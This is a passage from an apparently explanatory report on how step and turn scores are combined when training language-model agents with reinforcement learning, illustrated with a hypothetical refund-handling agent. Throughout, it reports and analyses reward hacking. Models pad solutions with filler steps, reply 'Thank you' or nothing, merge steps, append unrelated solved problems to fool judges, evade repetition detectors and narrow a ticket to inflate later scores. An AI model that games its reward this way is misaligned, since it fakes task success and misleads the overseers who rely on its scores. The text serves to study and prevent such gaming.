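An operator could test this by giving the agent the same set of requests under four conditions. In three of them, the agent's instructions would state the pass mark of 7.0 and a four-day mean of 7.6, 7.0 or 5.9, and in the fourth they would mention no score. A judge that couldn't see the instructions would then score the work. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 700 tasks per condition would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points, and fewer would do if the same requests produced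 similar scores each time.

The pattern across the conditions would matter more than any single difference. An agent that responds to the threshold as salespeople do should work best at 7.0 and worse at both 7.6 and 5.9. If it does best at 5.9, it is probably reacting to being told that its work has been poor rather than calculating the score it still needs. The test should also include a version with a linear reward, because the differences should then disappear.

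## Combining the scores of steps within a task

When a judge scores each step of a task, the operator needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the support agent handles a refund request in three steps, and the judge scores each from 0 to 1. The agent greets the customer politely (0.9), finds the right order (0.9) and promises a refund that company policy doesn't allow (0.2). It could then add three filler steps that each score 0.9 by thanking the customer, repeating the order number and wishing them a pleasant day. The window is one task with or without the filler, but the filler's effect on the task's score depends on the rule.

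| Combining rule | Three steps | With three filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Adding filler always raises the sum, which has no upper limit. Filler can't raise the mean above 0.9, but it does dilute the effect of the bad promise, and 11 filler steps would bring the mean to 0.85. The product falls with every step that scores below 1, which favours short answers. The minimum depends only on the worst step.

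The agent could also stop after finding the order and never answer the customer. The sum would then fall from 2.0 to 1.8, but the mean and the minimum would both rise to 0.9. So a rule that discourages padding can still encourage an agent to do too little.

These weaknesses matter less when the rule only chooses among finished answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) scores a maths solution by the probability that every step is correct, and uses that score to pick the best of many solutions. The model has already written those solutions and can't adapt them to the rule, whereas in training it produces more of whatever scored well.

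### Why summing step scores leads to padding

Training usually credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, as in the earlier four-turn conversation, so longer attempts can collect more credit. If every step scores 0.9, the first step gets a credit of 9 in a ten-step attempt and 18 in a twenty-step attempt.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added step scores to a reward for correct final answers while training a small model on maths problems. The model did worse than with the final-answer reward alone. It learned to write many short steps, and eventually steps containing only a single word or an emoji. The judge gave some of this filler low scores, such as 0.13 for a step that read "nothing". The step scores were summed, so even low positive scores raised the total, which reached 146 for the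 solution containing that step.

Summing can also give credit to the wrong steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows an attempt in which three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and four of the six solution steps after them scored below zero. The planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while a solution step that scored 0.90 got −0.17 because of the low scores that followed it. Training on these credits makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Models trained this way learned to explain how they would solve a problem without working it out.

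In Cheng and colleagues' main comparison, training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30 per cent on five maths tests, down from 39.5 per cent before training. An extra reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

### How the minimum rule works, and how models still exploited it

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In the refund example, the first three steps would each get 0.2 and the filler would get 0.

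They implement this by reweighting the scores and then adding them up as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of step $i$. The lowest scores get the largest weights, and a smaller $T$ brings the total closer to the true minimum. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the refund example totals 0.201 without the filler and 0.203 with it.

With this rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version of the model averaged 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent from rewarding only correct final answers. But at around step 270, the combined step reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing.

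This trick works because the judge receives only the text up to the step it is scoring, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even if the answer ends there. When the answer has only one step, that score is also the minimum. Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed in this way.

Cheng and colleagues therefore added a verifiable reward, given only when the final answer matches the known correct one, so a thank-you message can't earn it. They supplied correct answers for only about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, and training remained stable. The average score rose from 49.3 to 53.3 per cent, but nearly all of that gain came from one competition test, which rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent. The average of the other four tests rose by only 0.6 points. Two other models gained 2 and 3 points, so stability is the stronger argument for the verifiable reward.

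It doesn't rule out every failure. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. After 360 training steps, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward helped little, because the model found forms of repetition that a repetition detector missed.

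Training the judge differently can reduce gaming. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trained a step judge without human labels or known answers. Models still exploited this judge, but less often and less severely than they exploited one trained on labelled steps.

### The mean and the minimum on medical questions

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean and the minimum directly. Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions without giving it the correct answers. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, and a medical judge estimated the probability that each reasoning step was correct. Fan and colleagues combined these probabilities into one reward per response and trained the model with GRPO.

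| Combining rule | Reward by the end of training | Change in accuracy from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Close to 1.0 | −0.9 points |
| Minimum | About 0.73 to 0.75 | +8.5 points |

An operator who saw only the rewards would have chosen the mean. Fan and colleagues attribute the mean's failure to dilution, where extra high-scoring steps make up for a flawed one. With the minimum, the model could raise its reward only by improving its weakest step.

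The comparison covers one set of questions, and the model was trained on those same questions, without their answers, before being tested on them. Using the minimum also raised accuracy on three other datasets, by 1.1 points on one unfamiliar dataset, 6.6 on another, and 9.4 on a third that closely resembles the training questions.

Fan and colleagues also gave zero reward to any response without a readable final answer. This rule blocks empty replies and thank-you messages and, unlike a verifiable reward, doesn't require a known correct answer. But it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a model could still try to write one safe sentence and then guess.

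### Adding steps, merging steps and appending a solved problem

The way a formula treats the number of steps can push a model towards more steps or fewer. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw both effects in *ScalePRM* while training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Their judge checked each step and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on the solution.

One of their formulas combined the share of correct steps with the final verdict:

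$$r = 0.4 \times \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \times y$$

Here the judge marks $k$ of the $n$ steps as correct, and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if not. The model learned to split simple operations into several steps. After 80 training steps, it solved one problem in 19 steps. By training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer.

The gain from this can be very small. If the judge marks one step as wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But when all of a group's attempts get the same verdict, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps. GRPO then divides by the group's small standard deviation, so even minor differences produce full-sized advantages. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

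Another formula gave a correct step +1 and an incorrect step −1, and divided each by the number of steps in the solution. The model responded by putting its whole solution into a single step. Suppose a group contains two attempts, one with a single step and one with ten, and the judge approves every step. The single step earns 1 and each of the ten earns 0.1, so both attempts total 1. But the method then subtracts the group's average reward per step, which is 2/11, or about 0.18. The single step is left with about +0.82, and each of the ten with about −0.08, for a total of about −0.82.

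Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they subtracted an average step reward at every step. Their system used blank lines to separate steps, so the model stopped writing blank lines. Averaging over tokens instead of steps fixed this. The minimum rule had not prevented the problem because the bias came from the subtracted average, not from how the scores were combined.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward based only on the judge's verdict on the whole response. This reward contains no step count to inflate, but the model still exploited it by attempting the assigned problem and then adding an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, the judge gave a perfect 1.0 to a response in which the model answered a question about walking speed with 2.5 instead of the correct answer, 204, and then correctly multiplied a small matrix.

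With two versions of the judge, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The judge scored the whole response and still gave credit for the wrong problem, so judging a longer unit didn't prevent gaming.

Rahman and colleagues stopped this trick by giving no reward to a response unless it contained exactly one answer, in one marked place, with nothing after it. With these checks, training on the whole-response verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4 per cent on six maths tests, compared with 43.9 per cent for training on known correct answers. For the formulas that used step scores, they recommend penalties based on the number of steps.

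The support agent could use a similar trick by ending a failed refund request with a correct answer to a question nobody asked. A customer conversation has no single marked answer, so the operator would need a different check. For example, the operator could require the judge to quote the customer's request and then score only the parts of the conversation that address it.

### Controlling what counts as a step

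Padding and merging are easier when the model decides where its steps begin and end. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) asks the model to label its own steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and acknowledges that the model can earn more reward by splitting a large step into many small ones. Shortening the part of the solution that earns the reward only partly solves this.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts the reasoning into pieces of roughly equal length and caps the number of pieces, so the model doesn't control the division and extra line breaks or labels have no effect. A piece earns a positive reward only if it raises the model's confidence above its highest previous level, so repeating an earlier point earns nothing.

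Checking each step for accuracy doesn't prevent filler, because filler can be accurate. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that a model rewarded for steps that agreed with its source text learned to write correct sentences that added no information. The remedy was a repetition penalty that grows only when several sentences return to the same point, because penalising every sentence that resembles an earlier one would also punish useful steps in a long argument.

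Gao and colleagues kept the steps unchanged and limited how much reward they could add. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the steps in the refund example score 0, 0 and −0.7, so the filler adds nothing. An empty answer would also score 0, so Clip still needs a reward for completing the task. Their Delta method rewards the difference between neighbouring step scores. When these differences are added, the scores in between cancel out, so the total can't keep growing with the number of steps. Both methods stabilised training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

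For the support agent, the operator could define a step as one reply or one database lookup, as recorded by the support software. The agent then couldn't merge or split steps by changing its formatting. It could still send extra replies or make unnecessary lookups, so the operator would also need a combining rule that doesn't reward them.

### One wrong score can decide the minimum

If a task's score is the minimum of its step scores, one wrongly low score on a good step becomes the score for the whole task. Wrongly high scores on other steps can offset that error in a mean, but they don't affect the minimum. Independent errors therefore push the minimum down, and each extra step adds another chance of a wrongly low score.

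Suppose every step deserves 0.8 and the judge's scores vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean is 0.8 on average, whatever the number of steps. The table shows how the minimum changes with the number of steps. The last column covers a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts and wrongly fails 5 per cent of good steps.

| Steps in the task | Average minimum | Chance that at least one good step fails |
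|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.61 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.58 | 87% |

A good task with 40 steps therefore scores 0.58 on average, less than a mediocre one-step task that deserves 0.60. If all the attempts in a GRPO group have the same number of steps, this bias lowers every score equally and cancels out. If their lengths differ, training favours the shorter attempts even when the work is equally good, so noise in the judge can push a model towards fewer steps even if the formula has no flaw.

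Real error rates can be higher than 5 per cent. Rahman and colleagues annotated 788 steps from 75 solutions, or about ten steps per solution. A single check by their AI verifier agreed with them on 76 per cent of the steps, and the majority verdict from 16 checks agreed on 89 per cent. If a judge wrongly failed 11 per cent of good steps, only about 31 per cent of perfect ten-step solutions would pass every step. If it wrongly failed 24 per cent, about 6 per cent would. The verifier's disagreements with the annotators went in both directions and may cluster in the same solutions, so these pass rates only illustrate how quickly errors add up.

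Averaging several scores for each step reduces the bias. In the example above, averaging four independent scores per step would halve the standard deviation to 0.05 and raise the average minimum for ten steps from 0.65 to 0.72. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the scores share, such as those from a judge that always marks apologies down.

The operator could also use the second-lowest score, which a single mistake by the judge can't pull down. But this would let the agent get away with one bad step per task. In the refund example, the second-lowest score is 0.9, so the forbidden promise wouldn't lower the task's score.

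### Rules between the mean and the minimum

The mean can do better when the step scores aren't the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used them only to choose which attempts to train on. Average accuracy was 50.9 per cent with the minimum and 50.6 per cent with the sum, both lower than with the mean. The paper's explanation is that one badly scored step can distort the minimum, while the sum favours longer attempts. This is consistent with the medical study. When step scores only filter attempts, a model gains less from diluting its mistakes, so errors by the judge probably matter more than gaming.

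Other methods keep the steps separate instead of giving the whole attempt one score. *VeriGate* does this because one biased step score can distort the score for the attempt. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of the steps that follow, on the grounds that later steps give more evidence of whether an earlier one was useful. Adding the scores smooths out random errors, but Cheng and colleagues blame summing for padding.

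*BoT-GRPO* (2026) sets the score of every step after the first error to zero. In its tests on competition maths, this worked much better than scoring each step independently, which barely improved the model. Filler after a mistake earns nothing, but filler before it can still earn credit. If the judge wrongly fails a step, all the good steps after it lose their credit.

Softer penalties reduce this risk. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies the reward by a factor for each type of low-value step:

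$$\Phi = \prod_k (1-\lambda_k r_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the share of steps of type $k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda_k$ at 0.5, a solution with a third of its steps wrong keeps 83 per cent of its reward, and one with every step wrong keeps half. A single category could reduce a plain product to zero. Filler could dilute the penalty because it depends on a share, so *SCOPE-RL* also rewards a high density of useful steps and applies a mild penalty for length.

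The best evidence for softer penalties comes from rubrics, where the judge scores several criteria for one response instead of several steps. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), Lv, Chen and colleagues studied criteria that depend on each other. For example, a response shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. They compared three rules in otherwise identical training runs:

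| Combining rule | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum that ignores dependencies | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if the prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Reduced credit if the prerequisite looks doubtful | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Suppose a response scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.3 for factual accuracy. The weighted sum counts the full 0.9, the strict rule counts 0, and the soft rule counts about 0.40 with the setting that Lv and colleagues use for a strong prerequisite. They suggest that the strict rule did worst because it threw away valid credit whenever the judge was wrong about the prerequisite. A strict rule could do the same when combining the scores of steps, but they didn't test this.

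The strength of the penalty also seems to matter for the minimum rule. Cheng and colleagues tried three values of $T$. The average was 45.6 per cent at 0.1 and 42.8 per cent at both 0.01, which is closer to the true minimum, and 1.0, which is further from it. Most of the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 came from two competition tests, so this is weak evidence for any particular setting.

An operator can find some of these weaknesses before training. Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and added nonsense at the end or repeated a step in the middle. When the step scores were summed, the padded versions scored far higher than the originals. The support agent's operator could run the same test on a few hundred good conversations, and also try versions with merged steps, a missing answer, a lone thank-you or an extra solved request. If any version scores higher than the original conversation,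 training is likely to encourage it.

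## Rewarding each turn or the whole task in training

An operator who doesn't want to combine step scores can have the judge score only the finished task. Training then gives the good and bad turns of an attempt equal credit. A turn reward (a process reward for a single turn) assigns credit more precisely, but it also trains the agent to do whatever the judge scores highly in one turn.

### Why one reward is a noisy signal for each turn

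Suppose the support agent's conversations have six turns, each with an independent and equally large effect on the final score. In one attempt, the third turn is one standard deviation better than usual. The combined effect of the other five turns has a standard deviation √5 (about 2.2) times that of a single turn. They therefore have about a 33 per cent chance of pulling the attempt below average, in which case training makes the good turn less likely. In a 60-turn task the chance is 45 per cent, close to that of a coin toss.

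Training can still work, because the effects of the other turns cancel out over many attempts, but it takes longer. The number of attempts needed to measure one turn's value grows in proportion to the number of other turns, so a 60-turn task needs about 12 times as many as a six-turn task.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the signal for a turn into three parts. Let $\mu$ be the average final score, $V$ the score to expect just before the turn, $Q$ the score to expect just after it, and $R$ the actual score:

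$$R - \mu = (R - Q) + (Q - V) + (V - \mu)$$

Only the middle part, $Q - V$, measures the turn's own effect. For example, suppose attempts at a refund request average 7, but in one of them the agent has already found the right order, so the expected score is 8. The agent then promises a refund that the policy forbids, which lowers the expected score to 6.5. The customer happens to accept a replacement instead, and the judge gives a 9. The promise's effect was 6.5 − 8 = −1.5, but its credit in training is 9 − 7 = +2.

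If the judge scores the turn directly, the length of the task no longer matters. If the judge's independent error were as large as the usual variation between turns, training would push a good turn in the wrong direction 16 per cent of the time. Shared error is the greater danger because more training only strengthens whatever the judge overrates.

Agents often work on long tasks. In one software-engineering set-up cited by Zhang (2026), they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Zhang's survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, covers 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused a result. Zhang treats a judge's turn scores as a stand-in for a turn's real effect until someone has checked them against what happens when the agent acts differently at the same point.

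### Whether turn rewards are necessary in theory

An outcome reward contains less detail than a set of turn rewards, but a learner may be able to recover the missing detail. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that grows as a power of the task's length.

Their method first estimates what each step is worth. It looks for step values whose sums best match the total rewards of past attempts, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only totals. It then trains on the estimated values as if they were real step rewards. The error is at most proportional to

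$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures how well the past attempts cover the situations the new agent will encounter and the actions it will take. This coverage is measured over individual steps, so the data needn't contain whole attempts like the new agent's, which would be a much harder condition to meet.

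Attempts that grow as a power of the task's length can still become numerous. To keep this bound the same when a task grows from six steps to 60, the operator would need 1,000 times as many attempts. The bound describes the worst case, so the number actually needed may be far lower. The proof also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, which may not hold for a conversation that one forbidden promise can ruin.

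Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step rewards probably comes from weaknesses in training algorithms. This conclusion is compatible with the noise calculation above, because GRPO treats every token alike instead of first estimating the value of each step.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO does distinguish between steps when several attempts begin with exactly the same words. Suppose that in the earlier group of eight refund attempts, which had a mean score of 7, the attempts that scored 9, 5 and 6 share an opening. Their advantages are +2, −2 and −1, so the net push on the opening is negative, just as if the opening had been scored 6.67, the average of the three. Sullivan and Koller prove that this equivalence is exact for a common version of GRPO that makes one update per batch.

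They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and found some shared wording in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts. But the overlap may cover only a small part of each attempt. Once two attempts differ by a single word, everything after that word gets only the ordinary outcome reward. In a 60-turn task, most turns are likely to come after that point.

The equivalence also adds no information, because the hidden step rewards produce exactly the same update as the outcome reward. But it does expose a side effect in the example, where the shared opening loses probability even though it led to the best attempt. The three attempts' pushes on that opening add up to three times their average. Sullivan and Koller divided the push on each token by the number of attempts that shared it. On five maths tests, this raised a Qwen model's average from 48.4 to 55.8 per cent in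 one setting and from 53.9 to 57.4 in another. A Llama model's average rose slightly in one setting and fell slightly in the other.

### A comparison on video-editing tasks

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested outcome and turn rewards on an agent that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. In some tasks, the agent had to choose shots, put them in order or trim them, which took the untrained model 15 to 22 turns on average. In the longest tasks, it had to add sound and transitions, which took an average of 87 turns, with a limit of 100.

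Each finished edit received an outcome score from 0 to 1. A program scored the choice and order of shots by comparing them with the released trailer. The score for trimmed shots combined a similar comparison with the verdict of an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also scored sound and transitions on its own. An attempt that didn't deliver a valid file scored 0.

Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the turns. It read the record ten turns at a time and gave each turn +1, 0 or −1, and Zhao and colleagues averaged three independent votes. They then added the turn score to the outcome advantage:

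$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{turn}}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage of attempt $i$. The term $A_{i,t}^{\text{turn}}$ compares the score of turn $t$ with the scores of the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

All versions trained for 50 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. One used only the outcome reward. Another kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout. A third kept it at 0.5 for the first 20 updates, then gradually reduced it to zero by update 30.

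| Training | Overall score | Score on the longest tasks | Average turns | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Fixed turn reward added | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Faded turn reward added | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

Almost 90% of the faded scheme's overall lead over the outcome reward came from the longest tasks. On the other tasks, the two scored nearly the same, averaging 0.568 and 0.559.

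The noise calculation predicts this pattern, because an outcome reward should work worst when a task has many turns of mixed quality. When Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the untrained model's turns, it rated 17 per cent of those in the longest tasks as good and 36 per cent as bad. In the other kinds of task, it rated 43 to 55 per cent as good and only 9 to 12 per cent as bad. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but sound editing also differs from the other work in ways unrelated to length.

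### How the fixed turn reward went wrong

Under the fixed scheme, the turn scores kept rising while the outcome scores fell after update 30. The agent made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 under the outcome reward, and often ran out of turns or space before it delivered anything. When choosing shots, it scored 0.482, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and close to the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every shot.

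Summing caused the cases of step inflation, but it didn't cause this, because each turn received credit only for its own score. A likelier cause is the judge's instructions, which gave +1 for finding new and relevant information but 0 for routine file operations, so looking at one more frame could earn more than writing the file that completed the task.

Comparing attempts turn by turn may have made this worse. Turn 40 was compared only with turn 40 of other attempts, so an attempt that had finished at turn 35 was left out. The turn reward therefore never reflected whether finishing was better than carrying on. A support agent trained this way might keep asking sensible questions without ever resolving the refund.

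Fading kept some of the early benefits. The agent looked at 130 frames per run, compared with 84 under the outcome reward, but still usually finished. More detailed feedback did not always help. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that received a suggestion from Gemini at every turn, and the overall score fell sharply to 0.044.

The experiment used one model and 81 test tasks, too few to establish how large the benefit of fading is. Each scheme had a single training run, and the faded run branched off from the fixed run after update 20. Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on every task four times, which reduces chance variation in its performance but not the variation between training runs. Only 26 test tasks were of the longest kind, and an AI judge supplied the whole outcome score for those. The judge came from the same family as the model that scored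 the turns, so a shared preference could explain part of the gain.

The fixed scheme's failure is clearer. About 143 of its 324 test runs hit a limit, compared with one run under the outcome reward. That difference is far too large to be explained by chance variation between test runs, although another training run might fail at a different point or not at all.

Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the turn reward after seeing where the fixed scheme went wrong. An operator with a new task wouldn't know the right moment. It would be safer to track outcome scores alongside turn scores and start fading the turn reward when the two diverge. This requires an outcome measure that doesn't come from the turn judge.

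### How much weight to give wrong steps

Another option is to keep the turn reward but give it less weight than the result. In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems whose answers a program could check. A general-purpose language model also read each solution and listed the wrong steps. Every token in a solution with the correct answer earned 2 points, and every token in a wrong step lost 1.

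| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token in a correct step | 2 | 0 |
| Token in a wrong step | 1 | −1 |

With these weights, even a wrong step in a successful solution earns more than a correct step in a failed one. If the penalty were also 2, both would earn 0. A penalty of 5 would give the wrong step −3, so the model could get a higher reward by writing safe steps that don't solve the problem.

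Xie and colleagues tried several penalties on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It averaged 29.3 per cent on three maths tests with a penalty of 0.1, 30.2 with 1, 29.5 with 2 and 26.2 with 5. Ordinary GRPO, which has no step judge, averaged 28.8 on the same tests, better than the heaviest penalty. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more, averaging 34.8 per cent on four maths tests compared with 31.2 for GRPO.

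*CAPO* argues that its judge is less open to reward hacking because it checks whether each step is correct instead of predicting whether the solution will succeed. But when the penalty was too high, answers grew longer and the reward per token rose while accuracy fell. The video-editing agent failed in much the same way. In both cases, the judge could score every step correctly and still reward the wrong overall behaviour.

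The two experiments differed on when step or turn feedback helped. Xie and colleagues found that step feedback could slow learning early in training and became more useful later, when many attempts already reached the right answer but differed in the quality of their steps. Zhao and colleagues got their best result by using turn feedback early and then removing it. Both results could be right for their own tasks, since the video-editing agent first had to learn to look at the footage, whereas the maths models could already write out solutions. An operator can't assume that either schedule will suit a support agent.

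### Working out a turn's credit from the final result

Training can reward a turn for how much it changes the expected result, $Q - V$ in the earlier equation, instead of using a judge's opinion of the turn. Jia and colleagues prove that this change is a sound basis for the reward. Rewarding the expected result itself, $Q$, can produce a worse agent. In an easy conversation, for instance, even a careless turn leaves a high expected score.

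Li and colleagues estimate this change with RTPO, a method that returns to the exact state before a turn, lets the agent try that turn several times, and runs each version to the end. All the versions have the same past, so differences in their final scores come from the turn itself and from chance afterwards. RTPO trains the last turn first and works backwards, so the agent has already learned to handle the later turns when it trains on an early one.

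RTPO averaged 61.66 per cent on eight tests of maths and factual questions, compared with 53.71 for GRPO and 36.97 for the untrained model. RTPO's average is 7.95 points higher than GRPO's, a relative improvement of about 15 per cent. The abstract gives the improvement over GRPO as 21.50 per cent, which is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

Better turn credit probably explains only part of this. RTPO also trains the model on the same text it saw during the attempt, and the GRPO runs did not. When Li and colleagues removed that difference, RTPO averaged 79.13 per cent on four maths tests and the best competing method averaged 78.15. That comparison didn't include GRPO.

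RTPO doesn't need a judge to score each turn, so the agent has no turn scores to exploit, though it can still exploit mistakes in the final score. Its main drawbacks are that it requires extra runs and simulated customers. Running seven versions of each turn would take 42 partial conversations for a six-turn conversation and 420 for a 60-turn task.

Restarting can also reveal whether an action helped or harmed, which Zhang shows a written record may not. Suppose the support agent offers vouchers only to customers with a hidden flag on their account, and every customer ends up satisfied. The flagged customers may have been satisfied only because they got vouchers. Or they may not have needed them, and vouchers would have annoyed the other customers. The records would look identical in both cases. If the operator restores the full state, including the flag, and runs the conversation with and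 without the voucher, the average difference in outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the voucher's effect under those conditions.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid the extra runs by using tasks with a known short answer. Their agents search through documents to answer hard questions. After each turn, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how likely it would be to write the correct answer, given everything found so far. Let $d_k$ be the remaining gap after turn $k$, which is large when the correct answer is unlikely and small when it is almost certain. The credit for the next turn is

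$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A turn that halves the gap gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A turn that finds nothing useful gets about 0, and a misleading one gets negative credit. As in Gao and colleagues' Delta method, the intermediate values cancel when the credits are added up, so extra turns can't raise the total unless they improve the final position.

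This protection against padding is exact only for the one-step formula. The version used in training also gave each turn some credit for progress over the next two turns, because a search may be useful only once the agent opens one of the results. It then combined this turn credit with the usual outcome reward.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
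| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |

These scores come from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches in a fixed collection of documents. TRACE also beat GRPO in three tests on the open web, but its advantage depended on the settings. With the heaviest weight on turn credit, the smaller model's score fell to 31.1, and with the longest look-ahead it fell to 28.9, below GRPO. Most of these comparisons rest on single training runs, so small differences mean little.

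The support agent could use TRACE for questions with one short answer, such as when a parcel left the warehouse. But a disputed refund may have several good resolutions, so the probability of one particular answer would be a poor measure of progress.

### Pooling several steps or tasks into one reward

The operator could also reward groups of turns, a middle option between rewarding every turn and rewarding the whole task. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study this choice mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. They divide an attempt of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and let the learner see one result per segment. They compare learners by regret, the total reward a learner loses before it finds the best behaviour.

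If each result is only a pass or a fail, long segments can be very costly. The upper limit on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty for one step. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of almost this size in the worst case.

This happens because one turn can have little effect on whether a long segment passes. In their model, a segment with a total reward of $x$ passes with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. If each of 12 turns is worth 0.5, the total is 6 and the chance of passing is 99.8 per cent. Changing one turn to −0.5 lowers that chance only to 99.3 per cent, a drop that would take thousands of attempts to detect during training. In a segment of three turns, the same change lowers the chance from 82 to 62 per cent.

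When the feedback is the sum of the step rewards instead of a pass or fail, the number of segments makes little difference. The learner can work out the value of each step by comparing sums from attempts with different mixtures of steps, as in Jia and colleagues' method. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), tested between 1 and 24 segments per attempt, with 20 runs of each algorithm. Shorter segments improved performance with pass-or-fail feedback, but segment length had only a mild effect with sums.

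An operator who needs a long training window should therefore give the learner the total score, not just whether it reached the pass mark. This advice is based on results from simple simulated problems and from algorithms that estimate the value of each step. GRPO doesn't estimate these values, so pooling scores may harm a language model trained with it more than the results for summed scores suggest.

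Both papers pool steps within one attempt, as did the earlier work on "bagged" rewards that Du and colleagues build on. Pooling separate tasks is a larger change, and its effect on a language model is an inference from the same arithmetic. If the support agent's reward for each task were the mean of that day's 50 scores, the signal for each task would include noise from the other 49. If the scores vary equally and independently across tasks, GRPO would need about 50 times as many attempts at each task for an equally precise signal.

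An operator could test this by training copies of the agent on the same simulated requests, with rewards pooled over 1, 5 and 50 tasks. The judge should still score each task separately, so that only the window changes. Repeating the test with a pass mark on the pooled score would show whether pooling does more harm when rewards are pass-or-fail, as it does in Du and colleagues' model.

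## Reward hacking across several steps and the credit horizon

A long credit horizon lets an agent game its scores through an early action that looks harmless or useless but makes a later score easier to raise. Suppose the support agent handles each request in two steps, first writing a ticket that lists what the customer wants and then writing a reply. The judge scores the ticket for accuracy and the reply for how well it deals with everything on the ticket. One customer received a broken kettle and also paid for it twice. The agent can list both problems or only the broken kettle, which is easy to replace. If it lists only the kettle, the judge takes off just one point, because everything on the ticket is true.

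| | Complete ticket | Narrow ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the ticket | 8 | 7 |
| Score for the reply | 6 | 10 |
| Credit for the ticket if the reply's score counts | 14 | 17 |
| Credit for the ticket if it doesn't | 8 | 7 |

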